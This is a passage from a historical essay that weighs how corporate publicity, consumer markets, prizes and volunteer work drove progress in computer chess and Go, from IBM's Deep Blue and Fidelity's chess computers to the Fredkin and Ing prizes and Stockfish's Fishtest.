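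According to the passage, Watson was not amused because stockholders at the last meeting had asked him to explain the money IBM was wasting on games. The Chessprogramming wiki probably took this text from McCorduck's 1979 history *Machines Who Think*, which it lists among its references and which relies heavily on interviews. If so, the complaint reached print about twenty years after the event, as Bernstein remembered it. Minutes of the meeting would be stronger evidence, but this account is better sourced than the share-price story because Bernstein was close to the events and had no obvious reason to invent a complaint about his own work.

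Both stories can be true, since a television audience may admire a checkers program while some IBM shareholders object to paying for chess. Publicity from games could hurt a project as well as help it, especially when the customers were cautious businesses. The complaint did not end game programming at IBM, where Samuel stayed for several more years, but the company did not make chess a major project again until 1989.

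### Deep Blue

In late 1989 IBM hired Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell from the Carnegie Mellon group that had built Deep Thought. Earlier that year, world champion Garry Kasparov had beaten the machine in both games of a match. Campbell recalled in *20 Years after Deep Blue*, a Scientific American interview, that the Carnegie Mellon students had worked on "a shoestring budget." He said IBM wanted to know whether the best human players had something that computers could not match for the foreseeable future. The team thought a computer could win within a few years, while other researchers expected it to take decades.

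The core team stayed small. According to IBM's history, it included Joe Hoane, Jerry Brody and C. J. Tan alongside Hsu and Campbell. The company later hired grandmasters, including Joel Benjamin, to help choose openings and look for weaknesses in the machine's play.

IBM's greatest advantage over a university was hardware. A general-purpose supercomputer ran the first part of each search and passed the deeper part to custom chess chips, which generated moves and scored positions in hardware. According to Illumin, an engineering magazine at the University of Southern California, the 1997 machine had 480 of these chips on 30 processors, although IBM's history gives 32 processors. IBM puts its speed at 200 million positions per second, compared with 1,100 for an MIT program of 1962. Campbell gave a range of 100 to 200 million, depending on the position. But the chips contained much of the chess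 knowledge, so the team could not easily correct some of the weaknesses that the grandmasters found.

Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game but lost the match 4–2, and Kasparov collected $400,000. Before the rematch, the team roughly doubled the machine's speed with new hardware and added circuits that recognized more features of a position. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. Yao (2022), in *25 Years Ago Today*, gives the prize as $1.1 million. IBM's history doesn't give the cost of the whole project, which included eight years of salaries, two generations of match hardware and time on a supercomputer.

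Kasparov asked for another match. Campbell said IBM refused because the team had achieved its goal of showing that a computer could beat the world champion, and it was time to turn to other research. The machine went to the Smithsonian.

Kasparov complained that IBM had cared more about winning than about a fair experiment. He accused the team of letting a grandmaster choose some of the machine's moves in the second game, but Illumin notes that nobody found evidence for this. He had better grounds to complain that the team had studied all his games before the match while keeping Deep Blue's practice games secret. IBM's own history also mentions methods to disguise the computer's strategy. Human players prepare in secret too, but a scientific test of a machine's strength would normally let others examine how it plays.

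Six games are also too few to show which player was stronger. Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6, or about 0.58, which corresponds to an Elo advantage of 58 points. If the two players had been equal, with a 50 percent chance of a draw in each game and a 25 percent chance of a win for either side, Deep Blue would still have had about a 39 percent chance of scoring 3½ or more. Nealey won his postal rematch against Samuel's program by the same margin, and the result did little to change the program's reputation.

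Campbell's recollections support the view that the Deep Blue project aimed to be first, which took only one victory, rather than to measure the gap between people and machines, which would have taken more games. He went into the last game expecting a draw "and a likely rematch," so the project would probably have continued if Deep Blue had scored half a point less. The team's curiosity may have been entirely sincere, but IBM's decision to stop seems to have depended on a result that settled little about playing strength and made headlines around the world.

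### What the 1997 victory was worth to IBM

Illumin claims that IBM's share price "soared" after the match, but gives no figures or source. The same passage says that Hsu joined IBM after the victory, when he had in fact joined eight years earlier. IBM's own history does not mention the share price, although the company would have had good reason to report a gain it could demonstrate.

A sound estimate of the match's effect on IBM's share price would compare IBM's shares with those of similar companies over the days of the match and allow for other news. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because American technology shares were rising strongly in 1997, and IBM split its shares two for one that May, which halved the quoted price.

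Popular retellings also value the free publicity at around $500 million, but neither IBM's history nor Campbell's interview supports that number. People usually make such estimates by pricing news coverage as if the company had bought the same space for advertisements. This measures how many people heard of Deep Blue, but not how many bought an IBM computer as a result.

The commonly cited figures for the prize money and Deep Blue's approximate speed have reasonable sources, but those for IBM's share price and the value of the publicity do not. Publicity could still explain IBM's spending, because a company may pay for publicity that it only expects to be valuable. The prize, the New York venue and the secrecy are evidence that IBM expected this.

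IBM also claims that Deep Blue's design helped with drug discovery, financial modelling and data mining. Experience with large parallel computers may have carried over to these fields, but the company describes no product that depended on Deep Blue, and circuits that generate chess moves have no other use.

Researchers learned more from a cheaper IBM project of the same period, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which needed no supercomputer or million-dollar match. The program learned backgammon by playing itself and adjusting its estimate of the chance of winning, in a way that resembles Samuel's second method. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* reports that TD-Gammon played about 300,000 games in a month on a single workstation, and won 19 of 38 games at a World Cup of Backgammon event in 1992. Campbell said learning methods were then too primitive to help much with Deep Blue, and he was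 probably right about chess. But AlphaZero later had far more in common with TD-Gammon than with Deep Blue.

### Belle, Cray Blitz and Watson

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built the chess machine Belle at Bell Labs with his colleague Joe Condon. Its special circuits examined about 160,000 positions per second, and it won the world computer chess championship in 1980. Belle may have added to the laboratory's reputation, but it could not help its owner, AT&T, sell computers, because a 1956 settlement with the US government kept AT&T out of the computer business until the 1980s. Belle more likely came about because Bell Labs gave researchers like Thompson the same freedom that Greenblatt had at MIT.

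Belle, a hobby project at Bell Labs, influenced later machines even though the company had little commercial interest in it. Hsu based the move generator in his first chess chip on Belle's design, and his work on chess chips led to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Cray Research is a much clearer example of a company using games as advertising. It sold the world's fastest computers to a small number of laboratories and agencies, and a chess title was a simple way to display their speed. Robert Hyatt of the University of Southern Mississippi had already written a chess program called Blitz. He adapted it to Cray's machines with Albert Gower and Harry Nelson, and the company supplied computer time. Cray Blitz won the world computer chess championship in 1983 and 1986.

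Cray, like IBM with Samuel, gave time on expensive machines to people who wanted to write the program anyway. This made Cray Blitz stronger at once but did not secure a lasting lead. Deep Thought won the title in 1989, using student-designed chips that were better suited to chess than a general-purpose supercomputer.

IBM returned to public contests with Watson, a system that answered questions in ordinary English. In 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Unlike Deep Blue, Watson had an obvious commercial use, because businesses and hospitals need answers from their large collections of documents. According to Campbell, Watson learned from sources such as Wikipedia, and IBM then applied its name and some of its methods to business tasks, including the analysis of medical images.

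Winning a quiz turned out to be a poor predictor of success in medicine, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business. Yao reports that the company had begun its next public challenge, a computer that could debate with people, in 2012. IBM had moved on from *Jeopardy!* instead of building a better player, as it had with chess. Both moves are what the publicity account predicts, because a company looking for attention gains more from a new contest than from better play in one it has already won.

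### How much time company money saved

Companies had earlier contributed mostly spare machine time, but for Deep Blue IBM paid for a machine with 480 chess chips. Going from one chip to 480 takes almost nine doublings, since 2^9 is 512. If the speed of a single chip doubles every 18 months, one chip would match the combined speed of 480 after about 13 years. The extra chips saved at most that much time, because chips that search in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and programmers would have improved their software during the wait.

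Later matches suggest a smaller figure. Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on an ordinary computer with several processors, drew with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and beat him in 2006. IBM's money therefore probably brought the first match victory over a champion forward by five to nine years. This estimate is rough because Kramnik and Kasparov were different opponents and short matches are unreliable.

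Without the prospect of publicity from beating Garry Kasparov, IBM would have had little reason to put hundreds of custom chips into Deep Blue, a machine it could not sell. The date of the 1997 rematch also gave the team a deadline, but this seems to have mattered less than the machine's scale. Deep Blue's speed doubled in the fifteen months before the rematch, which was only slightly faster than the usual rate of improvement in computer hardware at the time.

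Publicity explains Deep Fritz much less well. Its programmers had neither a supercomputer nor Deep Blue's chips, which IBM had retired, yet their program reached a similar level within a decade. Work on checkers had largely stopped after Samuel's success, but chess programs kept improving after IBM left because many other people were still working on them, some of whom sold their programs to chess players.

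## The market for chess computers and chess software

Customers could keep paying for better chess programs long after a sponsor such as IBM had won its match and left. From 1977 several companies sold dedicated chess computers, which could only play chess. The argument that customers drove progress rests on the competition between these companies. Each could lose buyers to a rival with a stronger machine, so it had a reason to hire the best programmers, enter championships and release a better machine every year.

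### From the Chess Challenger to Mephisto

Fidelity Electronics, a Chicago company that made medical equipment and imported hearing aids, introduced the first dedicated chess computer, the Chess Challenger 1, in January 1977. Its owner, Sid Samole, said he got the idea from an episode of *Star Trek* (Grottling, 1988, *Thank You, Mr. Spock!*). He hired Ron Nelson, who was writing a chess program in his spare time. The Chess Challenger played below amateur level, but its novelty made it an instant success, according to the Computer History Museum's *Computer Chess Boards*. Fidelity's turnover doubled in 1977 and reached $40 million in 1980.

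Fidelity's best seller was the Chess Challenger 7 of 1979, but accounts of its sales differ widely. Samole told Grottling that the company had sold 600,000 of them and about 3 million computers in total. Stephen Schwartz, a retailer, put the number at "over a quarter million" in an article from about 1984, which Perkins (2001) posted online as *Pity the Poor Chess Computer Buyer*. Schwartz was describing the first rush of orders, so his figure may cover only part of the total. A collector's page, schaakcomputers.nl's *Fidelity*, attributes a figure of 500,000 to Samole, but in the 1988 interview he gave that number for another model, the Sensory 8. Samole knew the company's books, but he gave round numbers and had an interest in making them large.

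According to Schwartz, the machine cost under $120 in the United States and was slightly stronger than models that had sold for $250 to $300. At least five other companies then prepared machines. Two of them, Applied Concepts and Chafitz, brought in Kathe and Dan Spracklen, the married couple who had written the program Sargon. Machines with a new version of Sargon played at a rating of about 1500, roughly 300 to 400 points above earlier models. When the two companies fell out, Fidelity hired the Spracklens.

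International Players Chess News' *A History of Chess Computers* (1986) credits the couple with adding about 200 points to the rating of Fidelity's best machine within a few months. It calls the programmer "the most important element" in selling to tournament players. The prices and ratings in the table come from the same article.

| Year | Machine | List price | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
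| 1977–78 | First machines | Under $400 | Below 1000 |
| 1980 | Fidelity Sensory Challenger 8 | About $100 | Just over 1200 |
| 1982 | Fidelity Chess Challenger 9 | $165, later $195 | 1600 |
| 1983 | Novag Constellation | $200 | 1700 |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | $400 | 2018 |
| 1985 | Fidelity Excellence | $225 | 1800 |

Only the Super Constellation's rating is official. The magazine estimated the others, and its writers may have had something to sell, since the article quotes prices for second-hand machines much as a dealer would. Even so, the improvement is too large to be explained by biased estimates. By 1985 the Excellence was rated roughly 800 points above the first machines, though they had cost more, and a gap of 800 points gives the stronger machine an expected score of 0.99 against the weaker one.

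Faster processors account for only part of the improvement in chess computers. David Kittinger programmed both the Constellation and the later Super Constellation for Novag. The Super Constellation ran at 4.0 MHz, compared with 3.6 MHz for the fastest version of the Constellation. International Players Chess News estimated that the same increase in speed added perhaps 10 rating points to a Fidelity machine, but it rated the Super Constellation close to 200 points above its predecessor. Most of the difference came from Kittinger's work and from a larger memory, which held a program of 56 kilobytes instead of 16. Novag could pay for both because it expected to sell the machine.

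The world microcomputer championships publicly ranked the rival manufacturers' programs. Fidelity won or shared the first four, from 1980 to 1984, according to The Spacious Mind's *Fidelity Welcome Message*. Four programs shared the 1984 title, including one by Richard Lang and one by Hegener & Glaser, a Munich company that sold chess computers under the name Mephisto. Hegener & Glaser hired Lang that year. The Spacious Mind lists his programs as the winners of the next six championships, up to 1990. By 1989 Mephisto reportedly had over 90 percent of the German market.

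In 1992 Ed Schröder's Gideon, a commercial program, won the open world championship in Madrid, which set no limit on hardware. It finished ahead of programs running on much larger computers, though IBM's machine did not take part. Two years later Hegener & Glaser was selling the program in a module with a 14 MHz processor and one megabyte of working memory, according to rebel13.nl, a site about Schröder's programs.

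### Did buyers pay for strength?

Samole's own comments are the strongest evidence against this account. He told Grottling that cheaper machines had the largest share of the market and that most players could not beat even the older models. He sometimes wondered what the constant development was for. When Grottling asked whether Fidelity might buy the program of ChipTest, the machine built by students at Carnegie Mellon, Samole said it would cost customers $5,000 to $10,000 and sell 50 to 100 copies. He needed to sell at least 10,000 units to mass-produce a model.

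Fidelity sold all 500 of its 1982 Elite, then its strongest machine, at a list price of $1,000, for a total of $500,000. If the Chess Challenger 7 sold for $120, its retail sales came to $30 million by Schwartz's figure or $72 million by Samole's, so buyers spent at least 60 times as much on this weak machine as on the Elite.

Some of the improvements did not make the machines better at chess. Schwartz wrote that Fidelity added a synthetic voice to stave off competitors because it seemed unable to produce a stronger program. The rival Boris displayed remarks such as "I expected that." International Players Chess News complained that such features used up memory that could have held a better program. It also observed that the biggest group of buyers, players who never entered tournaments, could expect to lose every game to the top models and "certainly don't need anything stronger."

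Buyers cared about the rating printed on the box, but few could check it. At the end of 1981 the leading machines all played just below 1600, but most makers claimed ratings between 1700 and 1799. International Players Chess News explained that an accurate rating would have made a machine look weaker than its competitors and therefore impossible to sell. Schwartz noted that Fidelity put the 1771 rating of one model on the box of another that had a different program and ran at a different speed. Competition over ratings does not necessarily produce stronger play when it is easier to exaggerate a rating than to improve the program.

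Championship results were an unreliable guide to the machines on sale, since makers often entered machines that customers could not buy. According to Schwartz, the Novag Constellation that beat two masters at the US Open ran 50 percent faster than the one sold in shops. Samole of Fidelity said in 1988 that losing the world championship made no difference to his American sales, though it might hurt the company's reputation in Europe. He valued official rating tests more, and they cost him only about $2,000 each. He added that the honour of a title meant a great deal to his programmers.

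All this weakens the claim that customers demanded strength, but their money still helped fund stronger programs. A company pays to write a program once and can then copy it into cheap machines for almost nothing. In 1984 Fidelity sold the same program, Budapest, in a large wooden machine for $600 and in a smaller one for $250, according to International Players Chess News. Hundreds of thousands of people who would have been content with a weak opponent thus helped pay programmers who were trying to win championships.

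That money produced very good play on cheap processors, but not the strongest machines. Samole thought Fidelity had roughly caught up with Cray Blitz by 1988, but then Deep Thought appeared about 300 rating points ahead, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of about 85 percent. Samole did not want to close the gap completely. Fidelity had once released an Othello program that beat the reigning world champion, and afterwards it could hardly sell the program. If the same thing happened in chess, he said, Fidelity would have to shut down.

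### The decline of the dedicated machine

Fidelity stopped manufacturing in 1992, five years before any computer beat the world chess champion in a match. The market first began to shrink about a decade earlier. Schwartz blamed the decline on complicated controls, poor instructions and, above all, faulty machines. He estimated that around 15 percent of the industry's machines were defective, while the manufacturers admitted to 2 percent. Department stores grew tired of giving refunds and stopped selling the machines. Ten manufacturers were competing at the time, and Schwartz expected about three to survive.

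Hegener & Glaser bought Fidelity in 1989, reportedly for about $7 million. The Spacious Mind says the sale followed "huge financial losses." Chess Programming Wiki's *Sidney Samole*, an admiring biography, says Samole sensed a recession coming and sold "at the top of its value." The biography's account is hard to reconcile with Samole's comments a year before the sale, when he declined to reveal Fidelity's turnover and said he thought the industry would never again sell as much as in its early years. However, no published accounts confirm that Fidelity was already losing money, and Samole could have got a good price even if the company's best years were over.

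The losses after the sale are better documented. In 1992 Larry Kaufman, a chess master who reviewed the machines for the magazine *Computer Chess Reports*, wrote that Fidelity had lost over $3 million in 1991. In his review, which schaakcomputers.nl reprints, he partly blamed low prices. The Mach III, which Samole had planned to sell for about $500, was retailing for under $200. Fidelity had also sold machines it could not deliver in sufficient quantity or quality. The new owner laid off most of the staff and cancelled nearly all of the planned models.

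Hegener & Glaser soon had the same difficulties. Chess Programming Wiki's *Hegener & Glaser* lists an August 1992 German trade report on the collapse of the company's share price. Some accounts report a loss of 28 million marks that year, but the wiki describes the 28 million as the company's debts. In 1994 Saitek, a Hong Kong competitor, bought Hegener & Glaser for about 7 million marks. This made Saitek the world's largest manufacturer of chess computers, according to Schachcomputer.info's *Saitek En*. From 1996 Saitek put Garry Kasparov's name on its machines.

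Hegener & Glaser fell despite winning a run of titles. The Spacious Mind attributes its fall both to Fidelity's losses and to cheap, strong programs for personal computers.

### Programs for personal computers

Chess software for home computers is slightly older than the dedicated chess computer. Peter Jennings shipped the first copy of Microchess on December 18, 1976, as he recalls in Jennings (2006), *Microchess for the Kim-1*. The program and its data fitted into one kilobyte of memory. Early customers bought it as a printed listing and typed it in by hand. Histories commonly call Microchess the first microcomputer package to sell more than 50,000 copies, and Centre for Computing History's *Peter R. Jennings* makes the compatible claim that it was the first software to sell over 10,000. Later versions for more popular computers sold several million copies, according to Computer History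 Museum's *Early Microcomputer Chess*, and some of the early profits helped pay to market VisiCalc, one of the first spreadsheets.

For most of the 1980s, chess programs for home computers were weaker than dedicated chess computers. Schwartz estimated that they were about four years behind because machines made more money than programs, so the manufacturers had hired most of the good programmers. The publisher of Sargon III, the best program on disk in the mid-1980s, could not afford a team large enough to compete, according to International Players Chess News.

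Around 1990, personal computers gained the advantage over dedicated chess machines. Their owners had already paid for a fast processor and a large memory, so a publisher needed to sell only a disk. Lang switched to this market with Chess Genius. In 1994 the program, running on a Pentium computer, knocked Kasparov out of a rapid chess tournament in London. Chess Programming Wiki's *Dedicated Chess Computers* records that only one dedicated machine entered the 1995 microcomputer championship, and that it was the last to do so.

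The programmers took what they had learned on slow processors with them. Frans Morsch had written programs for several makers of cheap chess computers, and Mephisto and Saitek went to court over the rights to one of these programs. He also wrote Fritz, which the Hamburg company ChessBase published from 1991. A later version, Deep Fritz, beat Kramnik in 2006. Morsch's career is perhaps the best evidence for the influence of customers, who had been paying for his work since the 1980s.

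Commercial engines remained the strongest into the 2010s. Vasik Rajlich's Rybka led the rating lists from about 2006 to 2010, followed by Houdini and Komodo. Since the late 2010s, Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, has generally been stronger than any commercial engine.

In 2021 ChessBase charged about €100 for Fat Fritz 2, which was largely Stockfish with a different neural network. Stockfish's licence lets anyone sell the program, but the seller must give buyers the source code and the same rights to use and change it. The Stockfish developers sued ChessBase for breaking these terms, and the two sides settled in 2022.

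The companies that still earn money from engines in 2025 and 2026 mostly sell products and services built around them. ChessBase launched Fritz 20 in 2025 as a training partner, and also sells databases and video lessons. Chess.com, the largest chess site, earns money from memberships and advertising. It limits the number of detailed computer game reviews for free users and offers more to paying members. It bought Komodo in 2018 and has since developed another engine, Torch, which it uses on the site but does not sell separately. Its main competitor, Lichess, is a charity that offers free Stockfish analysis and relies on donations.

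Chess.com, a private company, does not publish how much of its income comes from analysis rather than lessons, playing features or advertisements. Its customers could get superhuman analysis for free, so they are presumably paying for explanations and convenience. People also still buy dedicated chess computers, even though their phones can play better chess. Most of the machines sold today play at beginner or intermediate level, according to Chess Programming Wiki.

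### Trade secrets

Programmers who sold their work had a reason to keep their methods secret. A university researcher who found a better way to search could benefit from publishing it, but commercial programmers such as Lang or Morsch would have helped their competitors by doing so. Fidelity did not announce when it changed the program inside a model, so collectors still disagree about which versions exist.

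Some ideas still spread, because programmers changed employers, as the Spracklens and Lang did, and anyone could buy a rival's machine and study how it played. In a 1992 review of a cheap machine called the Legend, Kaufman found "quite striking" similarities to Lang's early programs and suspected that its programmer, Gyula Horvath, had imitated them. Imitating a program by studying its play is slow, because the play reveals roughly which features of a position the program weights heavily but not how its code works.

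The best evidence that secrecy slowed progress is what happened after Fabien Letouzey published the source code of Fruit, one of the strongest engines of the time, in 2005. Other programmers studied it closely, and Rybka appeared within months. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association stripped Rybka of its world titles after a panel concluded that its author, Vasik Rajlich, had copied from Fruit and another program. Rajlich denied this, and the finding remains disputed. But he has said that he went through Fruit's code and took many ideas from it, which he could not have done with a closed-source program like Fritz.

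Secrecy among commercial programmers probably delayed the spread of good methods by some years, though nobody can measure the delay without knowing what they had already discovered. But they might have done less work if they had not been able to sell it.

### Why sales did not make Go programs strong

Go programs also had paying customers, especially in Japan, where publishers sold them from the 1980s onward. Some came from abroad, including Many Faces of Go by the American programmer David Fotland and Handtalk by Chen Zhixing, a retired chemistry professor in China. Their developers competed for sales and met at tournaments, much as chess programmers did.

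The programs nevertheless stayed weak. In Go, the weaker player may place extra stones on the board before the game begins, normally at most nine. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur player and computer Go researcher, gave the program Many Faces of Go 29 stones and still won.

Go programs advanced through Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 and commercial authors quickly adopted. David Fotland added it to Many Faces of Go by 2008, and publishers in Japan were soon selling Coulom's own program, Crazy Stone, and the Japanese program Zen. In 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a leading professional, after receiving a four-stone handicap.

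Chess and Go are an imperfect comparison because the Go market was probably smaller and Go is harder for a computer. But their programs also used different methods, which affected what a company could gain by investing. Every new processor made a minimax chess program stronger, so a chess company could sell an improved product each year and use the income to refine it further. Faster processors did little for the Go programs of the 1990s. Programmers had to add knowledge to them by hand, one pattern at a time, until Coulom published a better method.

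## Prestige, prizes and unpaid work

Many people who improved game programs had nothing to sell and little grant money. Some worked on chess to impress colleagues or the public, and some hoped to win a prize. Volunteers now develop Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. Prestige could speed up progress by attracting such people, but it could also steer them towards particular games and methods.

### Why researchers chose chess

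Early researchers usually said they chose chess for its clear rules and definite goal. Ensmenger replies that checkers, Nim and Go have clear rules too, so the game's structure cannot explain the choice. He looks instead at what people had built up around chess over the previous century.

In the West, chess was the game most closely associated with intellect. In 1973 Herbert Simon and his colleague William Chase wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." Many people in computing also played chess. Turing and Shannon were keen amateurs, and a 1965 article on hiring programmers advised managers to look for chess players. Someone who wrote a chess program in the 1960s could therefore expect colleagues to understand it and care how well it played.

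Chess players had also created much of what a programmer needed. Their notation recorded old games in a form that programmers could use, so they could store standard openings in a program and test it on published endgame puzzles. Correspondence players were used to opponents they never saw, so it was easy to arrange games against a distant computer. Tournaments already had rules for settling disputes, and ratings measured how much a program improved.

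Finally, Ensmenger argues that the visible progress of minimax programs made chess the model problem of artificial intelligence by the 1970s. The programs improved steadily as hardware got faster, which gave a field with few other successes something to show the public almost every year. Tournaments then rewarded small, reliable improvements to minimax, and programmers abandoned methods that might have taught them more but lost games.

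This explains the preference for chess over Go better than the preference for chess over checkers. Checkers also had a notation and a large literature, and Samuel tested his program on published master games. But checkers lacked chess's reputation as a test of intellect, and many people believed that Samuel had left no work to do on it. Reputation therefore probably mattered more than notation in the choice between chess and checkers.

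Even so, chess attracted fewer researchers than Simon had expected. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. *Computer Chess*, a 1994 article in Dr. Dobb's, reports that Simon defended the prediction when its author asked him about it in the 1960s. He said he had assumed that more people in artificial intelligence would work on the problem, so the ten years of effort had not yet taken place. This was a convenient excuse, but it suggests that prestige alone did not draw many researchers to the field.

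### Matches as public demonstrations

Ensmenger's main examples of chess as public theatre are a match between American and Soviet programs and a game against a philosopher.

Alexander Kronrod challenged John McCarthy to a match between their programs when McCarthy visited the Soviet Union in 1965. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the four games began at the end of 1966 and lasted nine months, and the Moscow program won 3–1. Ensmenger says the contest gained significance from the rivalry between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky in the early 1970s. That rivalry cannot explain why anybody arranged the match, which ended about five years before the two men played for the world title. The Cold War may still have made the match more interesting to newspapers.

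The result probably influenced programmers more than the publicity did. The American program chose its moves more as a person would, examining only a few plausible ones in each position, which Shannon had called a Type B strategy. The Moscow program examined every move to a fixed depth, his Type A. Shannon had expected Type A programs to be slow and weak. Four games prove little, but programmers could see that a Type A program had beaten a Type B one.

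The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked artificial intelligence in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He made fun of the chess programs of the time, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. Supporters of the field arranged for him to play MIT's program, Mac Hack, and he lost. The bulletin of a professional society for artificial intelligence celebrated the result in a headline. Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player, and one game could not refute his argument that human thought depends on the body and its surroundings. Ensmenger notes that researchers nevertheless widely used the game to deflect criticism. The Computer History Museum adds that leading figures in the field threatened journals that might publish Dreyfus.

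The Dreyfus game shows that a win at chess could help the public reputation of artificial intelligence, but it did less for chess programmers' standing with other scientists. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, a talk to a computing conference, McCarthy (1989) recalled that computer scientists had urged him to work on practical problems instead of "a backwater such as computer chess." In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*, statements for a conference panel, Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991) complained that other researchers did not appreciate computer chess.

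Funders were wary too. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) described a student who used chess positions to study how a program could match patterns. McCarthy persuaded a manager at the Pentagon's research agency that the work was worth supporting, but the manager asked that the student "kindly not acknowledge our support" when he published. McCarthy thought people would attack any work on chess as frivolous unless its publicity value justified the support. If he was right, a researcher who wanted funding for chess research had more reason to seek a famous victory than to study patterns.

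### Did prizes speed up the work?

A prize should matter most when it is large compared with the cost of winning it. It also has to go to people who can affect the result, and the best-known bet in computer chess hardly did.

In 1968 McCarthy told David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that it would not. Donald Michie, Seymour Papert of MIT and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California at Davis later joined McCarthy's side. In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, the best program at the time, by 3½ points to 1½. None of the four men who bet against Levy had written the program, which came from Northwestern University and ran on a Control Data machine that cost far more than the stake. Levy could win the bet by playing well, and he prepared quiet positions that gave the program little to calculate.

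Levy and the magazine *Omni* then offered $5,000, with no deadline, to the first program to beat him. Deep Thought did so in 1989, but it had beaten a grandmaster the year before, so its makers already had a larger goal.

In 1980, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered a much larger sum, $100,000, for the first program to beat the reigning world chess champion. Smaller Fredkin prizes went to the makers of Belle for reaching master level and to the Deep Thought students, who shared $10,000. On July 29, 1997, Hsu, Campbell and Joe Hoane of IBM received the main prize, according to Mental Floss' *A Brief History of Deep Blue, IBM's Chess Computer*. Fredkin said then that he had never doubted a computer would win, and that "the question has always been when."

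His money probably had little effect on the date. Dr. Dobb's reports Campbell's estimate that Deep Blue would cost IBM about $1 million, and remarks that the prize was therefore not much of an incentive. Campbell gave that figure several years before the machine was finished, and Ensmenger says IBM spent millions, so the prize covered a tenth of the cost at most. Inflation had roughly halved its value by 1997, and IBM itself put up $700,000 for the winner of the match and $400,000 for the loser. $10,000 was a more serious reward for students, who had few expenses and no salaries to pay.

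The 1994 article also contains a forecast that provides a rough test of whether Fredkin's money sped up progress. The article drew a straight line through the ratings of the best programs, which had gained about 40 points a year, and another through the ratings of the best humans, which had gained about two. The lines crossed in 1997. The forecast made no allowance for a surge of work inspired by the money, and it was correct to the year. This is weak evidence that the money made little difference, because the article also predicted that parallel hardware would bring the victory forward to 1994.

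In Go, the Taiwanese businessman Ing Chang-ki offered far more. From the mid-1980s his foundation sponsored an annual tournament for Go programs, and the winner could challenge young human players for a further prize. Each time a program won a challenge, the next prize was larger and the program received fewer extra stones at the start. The top prize, for beating a professional with no extra stones, was 40 million Taiwan dollars (well over a million US dollars).

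Programs won only the smaller prizes. In 1997 Handtalk won 250,000 Taiwan dollars, or about $9,000, by beating three children with an 11-stone handicap. The next prize, for winning with a nine-stone handicap, was 400,000 Taiwan dollars. Nobody had won it when the whole offer expired in 2000.

| Offer | Sum | Cost of winning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's bet, 1968 | £500 at first | Use of a computer worth millions of dollars | Levy won in 1978 |
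| Levy and *Omni* | $5,000 | Students' time and a small budget for chips | Deep Thought won in 1989 |
| Fredkin Prize, 1980 | $100,000 | At least $1 million | Deep Blue won in 1997 |
| Ing Prize, top level | About $1.3 million at the 2000 exchange rate | Unknown, because no adequate method existed | Expired in 2000 |

The Ing Prize is the better test of whether money can speed up progress, because it was large and the programs were improving slowly. It failed to produce a strong program in about fifteen years. Monte Carlo tree search transformed computer Go six years after the offer expired, and its inventors worked at universities and research institutes with no such prize to win. The tournaments did bring Go programmers together, so the foundation may have helped modestly. But a programmer who thought he had one chance in a thousand of winning the top prize would have valued it at only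 about $1,300, which would not justify years of risky research. He had a better chance of winning the next of the smaller prizes, and the surest way to do that was to keep adding patterns to an existing program.

### Stockfish and its volunteers

Stockfish began in 2008, when the Italian programmer Marco Costalba started building on Glaurung, a free engine by the Norwegian Tord Romstad. Anyone can propose a change to the code. It is hard to tell whether a change helps, because most successful ones add only a point or two to the engine's rating.

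Suppose a change is worth two Elo points. By the Elo formula, the new version should then score about 50.29 percent against the old one. If half the games are drawn, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, and the uncertainty in the average falls with the square root of the number of games. For the gain of 0.0029 to equal two standard errors, the number of games must be about

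(2 × 0.35 / 0.0029)² ≈ 60,000

At half a minute per game, this would take one processor core about three weeks. A hobbyist with one computer could test only a few ideas a year this way.

In 2013 Gary Linscott, an American programmer, created Fishtest, which distributes these games among volunteers' computers. It does not fix the number of games in advance. As the results come in, it calculates

L = ln(probability of the results if the change helps / probability if it does not)

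and stops when L reaches +2.94 or −2.94. The limit is ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps the risk of either kind of mistake to about 5 percent. A bad change usually fails early, so the volunteers' computers can move on to the next idea. *Lesson 17A Modern Chess AI Whitepaper v14* (2026) makes the same connection between progress and testing: programmers could tune engines on a large scale only once automated systems could play millions of games.

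By the middle of 2018, Fishtest had used more than 1,200 years of processor time and played over 840 million games, and both totals have since grown many times over. At five cents an hour, a typical price for renting a processor core, 1,200 years would have cost about half a million dollars. Volunteers had therefore given Stockfish computing time worth about five Fredkin Prizes within about five years. They had bought most of their computers for other purposes, just as Los Alamos had built MANIAC for physics, not chess.

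Stockfish gained roughly 120 rating points in Fishtest's first year, an unusually fast rise and about three times the yearly rate in the 1994 forecast. The comparison is loose because the ratings come from different lists and decades. Still, Fishtest gave the programmers a resource their commercial rivals lacked, and Stockfish soon joined those rivals at the top of the rating lists.

The volunteers' motives are harder to establish than the amount of time they gave. Stockfish publishes the names of its contributors, and Fishtest ranks the people who donate computer time, so both groups can earn public credit. When the developers sued ChessBase, they were defending a licence that brings them no income. Quick results may also attract programmers, who can learn within a day or so whether an idea works. These facts are consistent with a mixture of enjoyment, pride and belief in free software,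 but they are not enough to determine how much each matters.

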